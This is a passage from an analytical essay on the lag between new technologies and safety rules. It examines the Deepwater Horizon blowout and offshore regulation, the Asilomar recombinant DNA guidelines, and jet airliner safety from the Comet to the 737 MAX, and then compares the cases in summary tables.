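The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, concluded in 2014 that the drill pipe had buckled in the first minutes of the blowout. Earlier investigators had found that the pipe was bent but assumed this happened days later. The pressure was much higher inside the pipe than around it, and in the Board's account this pushed the pipe off center, where the blades of the blowout preventer's ram could not cut it properly. Technicians had also wired the preventer's two control systems incorrectly. One failed, and the other probably worked only because a dead battery canceled out the wiring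 error. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*, the CSB's investigators thought the ram probably closed, and that it could have sealed the well if the pipe had been straight.

Not everyone accepts this account. Hart Energy's *CSB applies new term explain Macondo drillpipe buckling* notes that the National Academy of Engineering had reached a different conclusion in 2011. Its columnist, who was not an engineer, suspected that oil and gas flowing upward had bent the pipe. In Insurance Journal's *Faulty Blowout Preventer Contributed to Deadly BP Spill* (2014), BP's spokesman said the Board's core findings agreed with earlier ones that blamed multiple causes and parties.

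The industry already knew that the ram was unreliable, although the exact way the pipe bent may have been new. A 2004 engineering study for the federal regulator examined 14 new rigs and could confirm for only three that the preventer would cut the drill pipe at the rig's maximum depth. The regulator did not require proof for the other 11.

### Stopping the flow

BP needed almost three months to stop the oil, and many of its methods had been tried three decades earlier. In June 1979 a Mexican exploratory well called Ixtoc I blew out in about 160 feet of water. Pemex, the state oil company, pumped in mud, fired metal balls into the well and lowered a steel cone over the leak. The well flowed for more than nine months and released about three million barrels before relief wells stopped it. In 2010 BP pumped in mud, fired rubber and other debris into the blowout preventer and lowered a steel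 dome. The dome failed because gas and cold water formed icy crystals that blocked it, which had not happened in Ixtoc's shallow water. On July 15 BP closed the well with a capping stack, a set of valves attached to the top of the failed preventer.

Cleanup methods had hardly changed since the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The National Commission observed in its volume of recommendations that crews in 2010 still used the same floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers, "to limited effect".

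Large spills were rare, so money spent preparing for one seemed wasted in most years. A company would also have had to pay the whole cost of better equipment that its competitors could then use. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 authorized federal research on spills, but Congress provided much less money than the act allowed, and the industry cut its own research in the years after the Exxon Valdez spill. The act also limited a company's liability for economic damage from an offshore well to $75 million, apart from cleanup costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules.

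Government approval did not ensure that oil companies' spill plans suited the Gulf of Mexico. At a House hearing in June 2010, members pointed out that four companies' plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there.

### A regulator that also collected the money

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased the seabed, collected royalties and enforced the safety rules. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said combining these roles produced "revenue trumping safety", as ENR reported in *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

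The agency was also small for its task. Its budget was lowest in 1996, just as deepwater development began to grow quickly. In 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast. William Reilly, the other co-chairman, said that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast of the profoundly sophisticated technologies" in use, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). The commission's staff also criticized the inspectors' outdated training and their closeness to the industry.

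The regulator's priorities may have reflected the country's. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that in the years before the spill, politicians and the public gradually came to favor oil production over environmental protection and drilling safety. If so, a differently organized agency might have faced similar pressure. After the accident, even the industry asked Congress to give its regulator more money. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* reports that the American Petroleum Institute and five other trade associations wrote to the appropriations committees when the administration was seeking an extra $100 million.

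### The British alternative

Britain had already tried a different approach. In July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea killed 167 of the 229 people on board, by the count in Acheampong et al. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen reported in 1990. Britain then moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which also promoted production, to the Health and Safety Executive, and in 1992 it began to require safety cases.

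A safety case is a document in which an operator identifies what could cause a major accident on its installation and shows that it has reduced those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator cannot run the installation until the regulator accepts the case. American inspectors mostly checked equipment against a list, so a rig could pass even if nobody had considered how a doubtful cement job and a confusing pressure test might combine.

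After the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) asked a panel of the National Research Council to review its inspections. In 1990 the panel recommended that the agency pay more attention to how companies managed safety. MMS considered requiring safety-management plans in 1991 but left them voluntary. In 2009 it proposed a limited requirement, covering only four of the usual dozen elements of such plans. Industry groups objected, and the rule was still unfinished when Macondo blew out.

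It is uncertain whether a safety case would have prevented the blowout. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that the companies could have operated more safely in American waters, but the regions differed in more than their rules. Acheampong et al. write that very little research has measured how the British regime affected safety. The near-disaster on Transocean's other rig also happened under that regime. Still, American officials had a working alternative available for almost two decades and did not require even a simplified version of it.

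### Whether deeper water means more accidents

In *The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance*, Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2013) analyzed blowouts, injuries, oil spills and other incidents that companies reported on Gulf production platforms between 1996 and 2010. They found that among platforms of similar age, output and number of producing wells, the probability of an incident rose with every additional 100 feet of water.

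This result bears on Macondo only indirectly. *Preliminary Empirical Assessment of Offshore Production Platforms in the Gulf of Mexico*, an earlier version of the work, covered 3,020 oil-producing platforms, whereas the Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that drilled exploratory wells. Most incidents in such data are far less serious than a major blowout, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a higher chance of catastrophe. Companies also reported the incidents themselves, and deepwater operators, which tend to be larger firms, may have reported a larger share of theirs. The correlation supports closer oversight of deepwater platforms but does not show that depth itself caused the incidents.

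### New rules after 2010

Regulators issued two new sets of rules in October 2010. One tightened the requirements for cement, well design and blowout preventers. The other required every operator to have a safety and environmental management system, with written procedures, a hazard analysis and regular audits. The second set made compulsory most of what MMS had left voluntary since the 1990s. It was still weaker than the British system, because an operator could start work without first getting the regulator to accept its plan.

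The government also stopped issuing deepwater drilling permits until companies could show that they had equipment to contain a blowout. Four large oil companies had promised $1 billion for a shared system, and an interim version with a capping stack was ready by February 2011. The system required hardly any new science. The industry had gone without such equipment for thirty years after Ixtoc, but had it within ten months of Macondo once permits depended on it.

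Stricter requirements for blowout preventers took longer. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), MMS's successor for safety, did not publish its main well-control rule until April 2016, and the first Trump administration revised it in May 2019. The Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) said the revision would remove "unnecessary regulatory burdens" while maintaining safety. The American Petroleum Institute told POGO, for its article *Rollback*, that the revision would improve safety and help the government regulate risks. BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule before the revision was published, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. In 2022 the Department of the Interior, by then under President Biden, said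 the 2019 revision had weakened certain safety provisions, and it restored some of them in August 2023.

In 2025 BSEE put the 2023 rule on its list for revision, along with an update to the safety-management rules that would add cybersecurity. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), which followed in February, proposes modest changes. Companies would have 120 days to begin investigating a failed preventer part, as under the 2019 version, instead of 90. They would send some failure reports only to an outside data collector, and would show BSEE their independent inspectors' qualifications only on request. BSEE expects no harm to safety and estimates that the whole industry would save about $43,000 a year. That is very little money, but the changes would probably do little damage. The proposal appears to be pending.

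The agencies have changed more. In 2010 and 2011, the Interior Department split MMS into BSEE for safety, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing and environmental reviews, and an office for revenue. On July 10, 2026, the Interior Secretary signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that merged the first two again. The order keeps revenue collection separate and leaves existing regulations in force. The department argues that the split duplicated management, and that reviews of the disaster blamed companies' operational failures rather than MMS's organization.

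The argument about duplication has some support. In the memoir *History of Operational Safety Awareness in the US Gulf of Mexico*, the engineer Arnold says the split introduced major inefficiencies, because one bureau approved drilling plans that affected the safety the other oversaw. But the department's summary of the reviews omits that the commission also blamed government oversight. The commission's co-chairmen thought the original split had not gone far enough, since the divisions still reported to the same official. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who investigated the regulators after the spill have warned that recombining them could weaken oversight.

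Staffing may matter more than how the bureaus are organized. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration has proposed cutting that to 874 (Saving Seafood, 2026). The merged agency will also oversee more oil leasing and the country's first offshore mining. In August 2026 the department also proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

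### Complexity or bad management

The commission acknowledged that deepwater drilling is complex. It compared the industry's achievements to space exploration and warned against blaming the accident on a single mistake. It lacked the power to compel testimony, and experts were still examining the blowout preventer when the commission reported. But a federal judge who heard much more evidence found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, and assigned it 67% of the fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%.

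People had identified several of the problems at Macondo before the explosion, so criticism of the decisions made there does not rest only on hindsight. Gagliano had calculated that the casing needed more centralizers, Halliburton's laboratory tests had shown unstable cement, and Transocean had nearly lost another well in the same way. The crew could have recognized from existing knowledge that 1,400 pounds of pressure meant something was wrong.

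Complexity did make it harder to put these facts together. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well, Halliburton cemented it and Transocean supplied the crew, so nobody on the rig had all the relevant information. But BP could have asked for Halliburton's test results, and Transocean could have sent its crew the lessons from the North Sea. The portfolio insurers' planned sales in 1987 were much harder to discover, because no one was responsible for collecting that information.

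A long run of successful wells probably also made people less careful, much as rising confidence may have done in the mortgage market. BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig on April 20, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That record counted injuries such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a crew can recognize a blowout.

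The same distinction makes it hard to tell whether drilling has become safer since. *An analysis of the trends in US offshore oil and gas safety*, using records up to 2017, found that the industry had improved but that the period after 2011 was not yet statistically different from earlier years. ISHN's *Feds offshore oil industry must not become complacent about safety* describes accidents that occurred under the new rules, including an explosion in 2012 that killed three workers and, within months, three losses of well control. No spill on the scale of Macondo has happened in American waters since 2010, but such spills were already so rare that their absence is weak evidence of improved safety.

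### The five dates

1. First large-scale use: 1994, when Auger began producing.
2. First credible warning: 2004, from the study of blowout preventers. Ixtoc had shown in 1979 how long an offshore blowout could last, though in shallow water.
3. First disaster: April 20, 2010.
4. First binding rule: October 2010, for the practices that failed at Macondo. MMS had regulated offshore drilling before then.
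5. Measured fall in harm: none that anyone can clearly credit to the new rules.

The adaptation lag has no firm end date, but sixteen years passed between Auger and the first new rules. A small part of that delay came from ignorance, mainly of how a drill pipe could buckle inside a blowout preventer. Most of it came from companies that saved time and money by refusing to pay for known precautions, and from a government that wanted the oil and refused to require them.

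## Recombinant DNA and passenger jets, where safeguards kept better pace

Some technologies have become safer much sooner than steamboats or offshore wells did. In 1974 biologists who had just learned to splice genes stopped some of their own experiments, although as far as anyone knew the technique had never hurt anybody. Jet airliners crashed often at first, but engineers and regulators usually found out why and changed the aircraft. Flying became much safer while also becoming much more common.

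### The first gene-splicing experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, which attach to matching ends on other DNA cut the same way. They can put the joined DNA into a bacterium, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself. When the bacterium multiplies, its descendants carry the foreign gene.

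In 1972, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a method for joining DNA from different species. He had used SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in laboratory animals. Before the paper appeared, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in the laboratory and that also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he postponed further work because he could not be certain his staff were safe. He also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

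In January 1973 Berg organized a meeting on laboratory safety at the Asilomar conference center in California. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued there that scientists should accept some risk because precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer.

By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a plasmid with a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the gene worked. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

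### The pause and the guidelines

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

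They asked only that scientists weigh other experiments with animal DNA carefully, and they admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The eleven signers of this "Berg letter" included Cohen and Boyer, who were among the people best able to do the experiments. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine found that everyone observed the pause.

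The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued those rules in July 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in preparing guidelines in both the United States and Western Europe.

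The NIH guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. At the lowest level, P1, scientists followed ordinary microbiological practice, and at P2 they took a few extra steps, such as avoiding fine sprays. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that outside, so that air leaked in instead of out. P4 added airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out, as in work with the deadliest known germs.

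Biological containment uses organisms that are unlikely to survive if they escape. EK1 required a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain further, so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests on animals to confirm this. The two kinds of barrier work best together, because a few spoonfuls of dense culture can contain ten billion bacteria, about 100 of which would survive a spill even at EK2.

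NIH could amend the guidelines as scientists gained experience. It loosened them substantially in December 1978 and again over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed only the lowest levels of containment.

### Why scientists could pause

Hardly anyone could do these experiments in 1974. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, recalled in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that because only "a very tiny number of people" were doing such work, it was possible to keep it more or less under control. Most of these researchers depended on NIH grants, and the agency could stop funding anyone who broke its rules. Companies did not yet have products to protect. Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first businesses built on the technique, only in 1976.

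The request was also modest. Scientists could easily tell whether an experiment was on the list, and they could do plenty of other research in the meantime. A vague appeal for caution or a ban on the whole field would probably have caused more arguments and had less effect. Imperiale finds it hard to imagine a meeting like Asilomar succeeding now, because the tools have become cheap and widespread.

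### Criticisms of Asilomar

Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived a complaint that scientists had judged the safety of their own research. Most of the people making the decision wanted to do the work. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the meeting's real legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation, not its particular rules. In their defense, the signers had delayed their own work, and they let reporters watch the debate. NIH later added more members from outside science to its advisory committee. But Imperiale himself has come to believe that researchers should not be the only people with a say.

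In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA research while a panel of residents studied it, and in 1977 the council adopted an ordinance regulating the work. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of such rules around Boston, concluded that they helped the biotechnology industry operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Its universities would have attracted companies anyway, so the rules may have contributed little to that growth, but they clearly did not drive the industry away.

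The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), objected that the 1975 meeting had excluded possible abuses of the research and ethical questions, including the genetic alteration of human beings. The exclusion was a choice, since the smaller 1973 meeting had discussed some of the ethics. A four-day meeting might never have agreed on laboratory rules if it had also tried to settle those questions.

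A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, covered weapons. It took effect a month after Asilomar, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program that used genetic engineering. Safeguards therefore kept up much better with accidents than with deliberate misuse. The organizers of the 2025 anniversary meeting put biological weapons on the program, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

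Others object that, in hindsight, the precautions delayed useful research for little benefit. Within a few years scientists had found that the risks were minimal, as many of them had expected. Berg thought the early caution may have helped the technology succeed, because common rules let work proceed smoothly and reassured the public. He also had a good argument for caution in 1974. Waiting would delay research by some months, while going ahead could, for all anyone knew, spread a new disease.

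But because the hazard was small, nobody can tell whether the guidelines would have contained a dangerous organism. Asilomar is good evidence that a small group and its main funder can act quickly on a warning, but weaker evidence that such action prevents disasters. Even so, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people still ask of new technologies, including artificial intelligence, whether this is "another Asilomar moment".

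### The Comet

Engineers had much more direct evidence about the dangers of jets. On May 2, 1952, the British-built de Havilland Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. The cabin's metal skin stretched and relaxed on every flight. After enough repetitions, metal can crack under a load it could easily bear once, a process engineers call fatigue.

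British rules required a cabin strong enough to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical rules, believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) found that until about the middle of 1952 nobody had realized that cabins needed further precautions. In June 1953 the board proposed a test in which engineers would pressurize a cabin 15,000 times, each time above its working pressure.

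De Havilland then ran its own test on the front section of a cabin, applying the working pressure 18,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurized flights, so the company took the result as proof of an ample margin. But it had earlier tested the same section at up to twice the working pressure. Engineers later recognized that this had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the corners, which slowed the growth of cracks, a protection the Comets in service did not have.

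On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and a committee could not find the cause. Engineers modified whatever they thought might have failed, for instance by putting steel plate around parts of the engines, and flights resumed in March. On April 8 a second Comet broke up near Naples.

Investigators then put an entire Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure. They used water because a cabin bursting in air would have destroyed much of the evidence. The aircraft had completed 1,231 pressure cycles in service and failed after another 1,825 in the tank, during a check at a third above the normal load. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof, which showed signs of fatigue beside a window.

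The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurized flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. An expert told the inquiry that the lives of seemingly identical structures could differ by a factor of at least nine. The lives of the three whole aircraft differed by much less than that, but de Havilland's test section had lasted twenty times as long as the Comet lost near Naples.

The inquiry published its findings, so other manufacturers could use them. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) explains how the findings changed aircraft design. Engineers had been building "safe-life" airframes, which they expected to retire before any serious crack appeared. In the late 1950s they adopted "fail-safe" design, in which other parts carry the load if one part breaks, and inspectors can find the damage before the aircraft is in danger.

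Not everyone learned this lesson in time. The US Air Force had accepted its B-47 bomber after testing only whether it could bear a heavy load once. Four B-47s broke up from fatigue within a month in 1958. The Air Force then inspected and repaired more than 1,600 aircraft, most of them by that October. In 1988 part of the cabin skin of an old Boeing 737 tore away in flight, which showed that many small cracks could join up in an aging aircraft. Engineers needed decades to understand fatigue, but they kept changing their designs and inspections as they learned.

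### The fall in accident rates

According to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 by 1969. The 1959 rate is rough because there were few jet flights that year. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025. Its departure totals, compared with an earlier total reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, imply a rate of about 0.11 per million departures for that decade. Boeing says the rate fell 60% from the previous decade, which implies about 0.27 for 2006–2015.

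Arnold Barnett of MIT has measured the risk to passengers for the decades in between. The figures below come from Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) and, for the first and last periods, from ScienceAlert.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
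| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), jet flights grew from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. More than 30,000 people have died aboard commercial jets since 1959 while the industry learned to make them safer, but safety improved faster than traffic grew.

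Airbus gives a fatal accident rate of 0.09 per million flights for 2025. That figure excludes the Air India crash that killed 260 people that June, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.11. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, also counts turboprops and reported eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about 0.21 per million (IATA 2026). A single year can mislead, but IATA's five-year average also improved, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

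Better aircraft explain part of the improvement. The third generation of jets, from 1980, introduced cockpit displays and systems that warn pilots about the ground ahead. Airbus calculates that the rate of crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower for that generation than for the one before. The fourth generation, from 1988, has computers that keep pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and its rate of fatal accidents from loss of control was 91% lower than the third generation's. Airbus makes most of the fourth-generation jets now flying, so it has an interest in this comparison. Pilot training, airports and air traffic control also improved over the same years.

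### How aviation learns from accidents

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international air travel, the country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it. Investigators look for causes and recommend changes, while courts decide who is to blame. In most major aviation countries, investigators work separately from the agency that approved the aircraft. Regulators can then issue airworthiness directives, which order every operator of a type of aircraft to inspect or repair it by a deadline or stop flying it. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no comparable way to require repairs on other boats after one failed.

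Most mistakes do not cause accidents, and only the people who made them may know about them. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Airlines also follow common standards for aircraft, crews and radio phrases, so a lesson from one country can apply in another.

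The system is incomplete. IATA found that countries had finished only 63% of the reports the convention requires on accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, they had finished 19%. But Russia and its neighbors had finished the highest share, 81%, and still had an accident rate well above the world average. Publishing a report probably helps only if airlines and regulators act on it.

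### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The MAX updated a 1960s design with larger engines mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

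American law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without ensuring that the FAA's engineers understood the change. Boeing had also obtained permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The committee blamed the company for withholding information and the agency for delegating so much that it failed to notice.

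Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer. Delegation saves the agency from hiring an expert on every component. But it works only if those employees can report problems without fear for their jobs and the regulator keeps enough expertise to question them. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to avoid any change that would require airlines to retrain pilots in simulators.

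Regulators also had a chance to act between the two crashes. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault. The next month, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In 1954 the Comet had also returned to service after an unexplained crash and then crashed again, but its engineers did not know what was wrong with it. In 2018 Boeing and the FAA knew how MCAS could fail, but they misjudged how soon it would happen again and how well pilots would cope.

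Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf.

### Conditions for fast learning

One advantage aviation had over the technologies in the earlier cases is that many of its failures kill no one. Boeing counts 306 jet accidents from 2016 to 2025, of which 31 were fatal, and far more incidents are too small to count as accidents. Engineers can study a cracked part or a scraped tail before the same fault causes a crash. Blowouts on the scale of Macondo and national falls in house prices are much rarer, so people had fewer chances to learn from milder versions.

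The causes of a crash are also relatively easy to find. Wreckage usually survives, and since the 1960s most airliners have carried flight recorders. Investigators can often identify a broken part or a mistaken action. Causes are harder to identify in a financial crisis, where thousands of firms affect one another. The Comet investigation was difficult because the wreckage lay under the sea, but investigators still found the cause within a year.

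Airlines have good reasons to share what they learn. Crews die in the same crashes as passengers, and one airline's disaster can frighten people away from the others. Personal danger alone is not enough, since steamboat engineers faced it for decades before effective boiler inspection. But airlines could also lose customers and their license to operate. In finance, by contrast, a swaps trader could collect a bonus years before a deal failed, and LTCM kept its positions secret because rivals could profit from knowing them.

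Finally, aviation had time between one generation of aircraft and the next. Airbus dates the four generations of jets to 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988. These gaps of 8 to 16 years meant that designers could often use years of experience with one aircraft when planning its successor. Even in 2025, fourth-generation jets made only 59% of flights. If new generations had arrived every few months, each would have gone into service before many of the previous one's faults had appeared.

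Recombinant DNA had almost none of these advantages, because there were no accidents to study. Its safeguards depended on people acting before they had proof of harm, while the work was still in a few laboratories and one agency paid for most of it. Such safeguards would have been much harder to arrange for an industry with thousands of customers.

### The five dates

| | Recombinant DNA | Passenger jets |
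|---|---|---|
| First large-scale use | 1982, when human insulin made by bacteria went on sale | May 1952, when the Comet entered service |
| First credible warning | 1971, from Pollack | Mid-1952, when engineers realized that cabins needed more protection against fatigue |
| First disaster | None from the hazards in the Berg letter | January 1954, near Elba |
| First binding rule | July 1976, for research that NIH funded | Before 1952 for airworthiness in general; the late 1950s for fail-safe design |
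| Measured fall in harm | None, because there was no recorded harm to reduce | By 1969 |

Recombinant DNA had no measurable adaptation lag, since its first binding rule came six years before large-scale use. For jets the lag was at most 17 years, about half as long as for steamboat boilers. The delay over the Comet was due to ignorance, since the engineers who tested its cabin misread the result in good faith. The 737 MAX was grounded late mainly because Boeing and the FAA failed to act on what they already knew.

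## Whether the cases show a general law

If societies generally learn to manage technologies more slowly than they invent them, the five dates should show long delays in very different industries, and ignorance should explain most of those delays. The table lists the cases by date of first large-scale use.

| Case | Large-scale use | Warning | Disaster | Binding rule | Measured fall in harm | Main cause of delay |
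|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | about 1820 | 1817 | 1824 | 1838 | 1853 (lag of 33 years) | Refusal, after some early ignorance |
| Passenger jets | 1952 | mid-1952 | 1954 | late 1950s, for fail-safe design | by 1969 (at most 17 years) | Ignorance, for the Comet |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | 1971 | none | 1976 | no recorded harm | No delay |
| Portfolio insurance | 1987 | August 1987 | October 1987 | October 1988 | too rare to measure | Ignorance |
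| Over-the-counter derivatives | by 1989 | 1994 | 1998 | 2010 | none shown | Refusal, from 1998 |
| Deepwater drilling | 1994 | 2004 | April 2010 | October 2010 | none shown | Mostly refusal |
| Mortgage securities and credit default swaps | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | none clearly due to the rules | Ignorance about the securities, refusal over the swaps |

The lag has an end date only for boilers and jets. It was shorter for jets, which might suggest that societies now adapt faster, but two cases are too few to show a trend. Boilers and airliners also failed often enough for people to judge safety rules by counting deaths. When disasters are rare, a rule can work for decades before anyone can tell that it does.

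Suppose that blowouts like Macondo happen once every 16 years on average, as the single one between 1994 and 2010 might suggest. If the new rules changed nothing and drilling stayed constant, the chance of seeing no such blowout for T years would be:

e^(−T/16)

For the 16 years since 2010, that comes to 37%. Regulators would need about 48 years without a blowout to bring it below 5%.

The wait between large-scale use and the first binding rule is easier to compare. It was 18 years for boilers, a few years for jets, one year for portfolio insurance, 21 for private derivatives, 16 for deepwater drilling and 9 for mortgage securities. For recombinant DNA, the rule came six years before large-scale use. The waits did not steadily lengthen or shorten over the two centuries. The derivatives and mortgage securities cases overlap, since the same 2010 act ended both waits.

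The causes of delay are more informative than the trend. During the three longest waits, for boilers, private derivatives and deepwater drilling, officials had a workable remedy for years but declined to adopt it. When ignorance was the main problem, as with the Comet and portfolio insurance, people acted fairly quickly once they had learned from a disaster what was wrong.

Countries also differed in how long they took to respond to the same hazard. France regulated steamboat boilers, Germany compensated injured workers and Britain required offshore safety cases, all before the United States took similar steps. The technology was broadly the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so the pace of invention explains little of the difference. Britain acted after the Piper Alpha disaster, however, so its lead was not a sign of unusual foresight.

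### The missing successes

In all six cases that ended in disaster, someone had given a credible warning between two months and seven years earlier. But nobody has a list of the equally confident warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

The choice of cases creates a similar problem. Suppose that 1,000 technologies come into use and society manages 990 of them before they do much harm. A historian who studies the ten famous disasters will find that the rules came late in all ten, and she could find the same if society had managed only 500. Few people write about the American limit on radiation leaking from microwave ovens, which took effect in 1971, before most households had one. The ratio of five slow cases to two faster ones therefore depends on which examples were picked and can't be used as a failure rate.

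The European Environment Agency's larger collection, *Late lessons from early warnings*, began with a 2001 volume of 14 case studies on hazards to workers, public health and the environment, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in every case there had been early warnings and no preventive action. The volume's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, a precaution against something harmless, but received none they considered suitable.

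Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in a chapter of the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist.

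Only four cases passed:

- the American program to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the science was unsettled for another third. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had overlooked a second hazard, or the remedy carried risks of its own.

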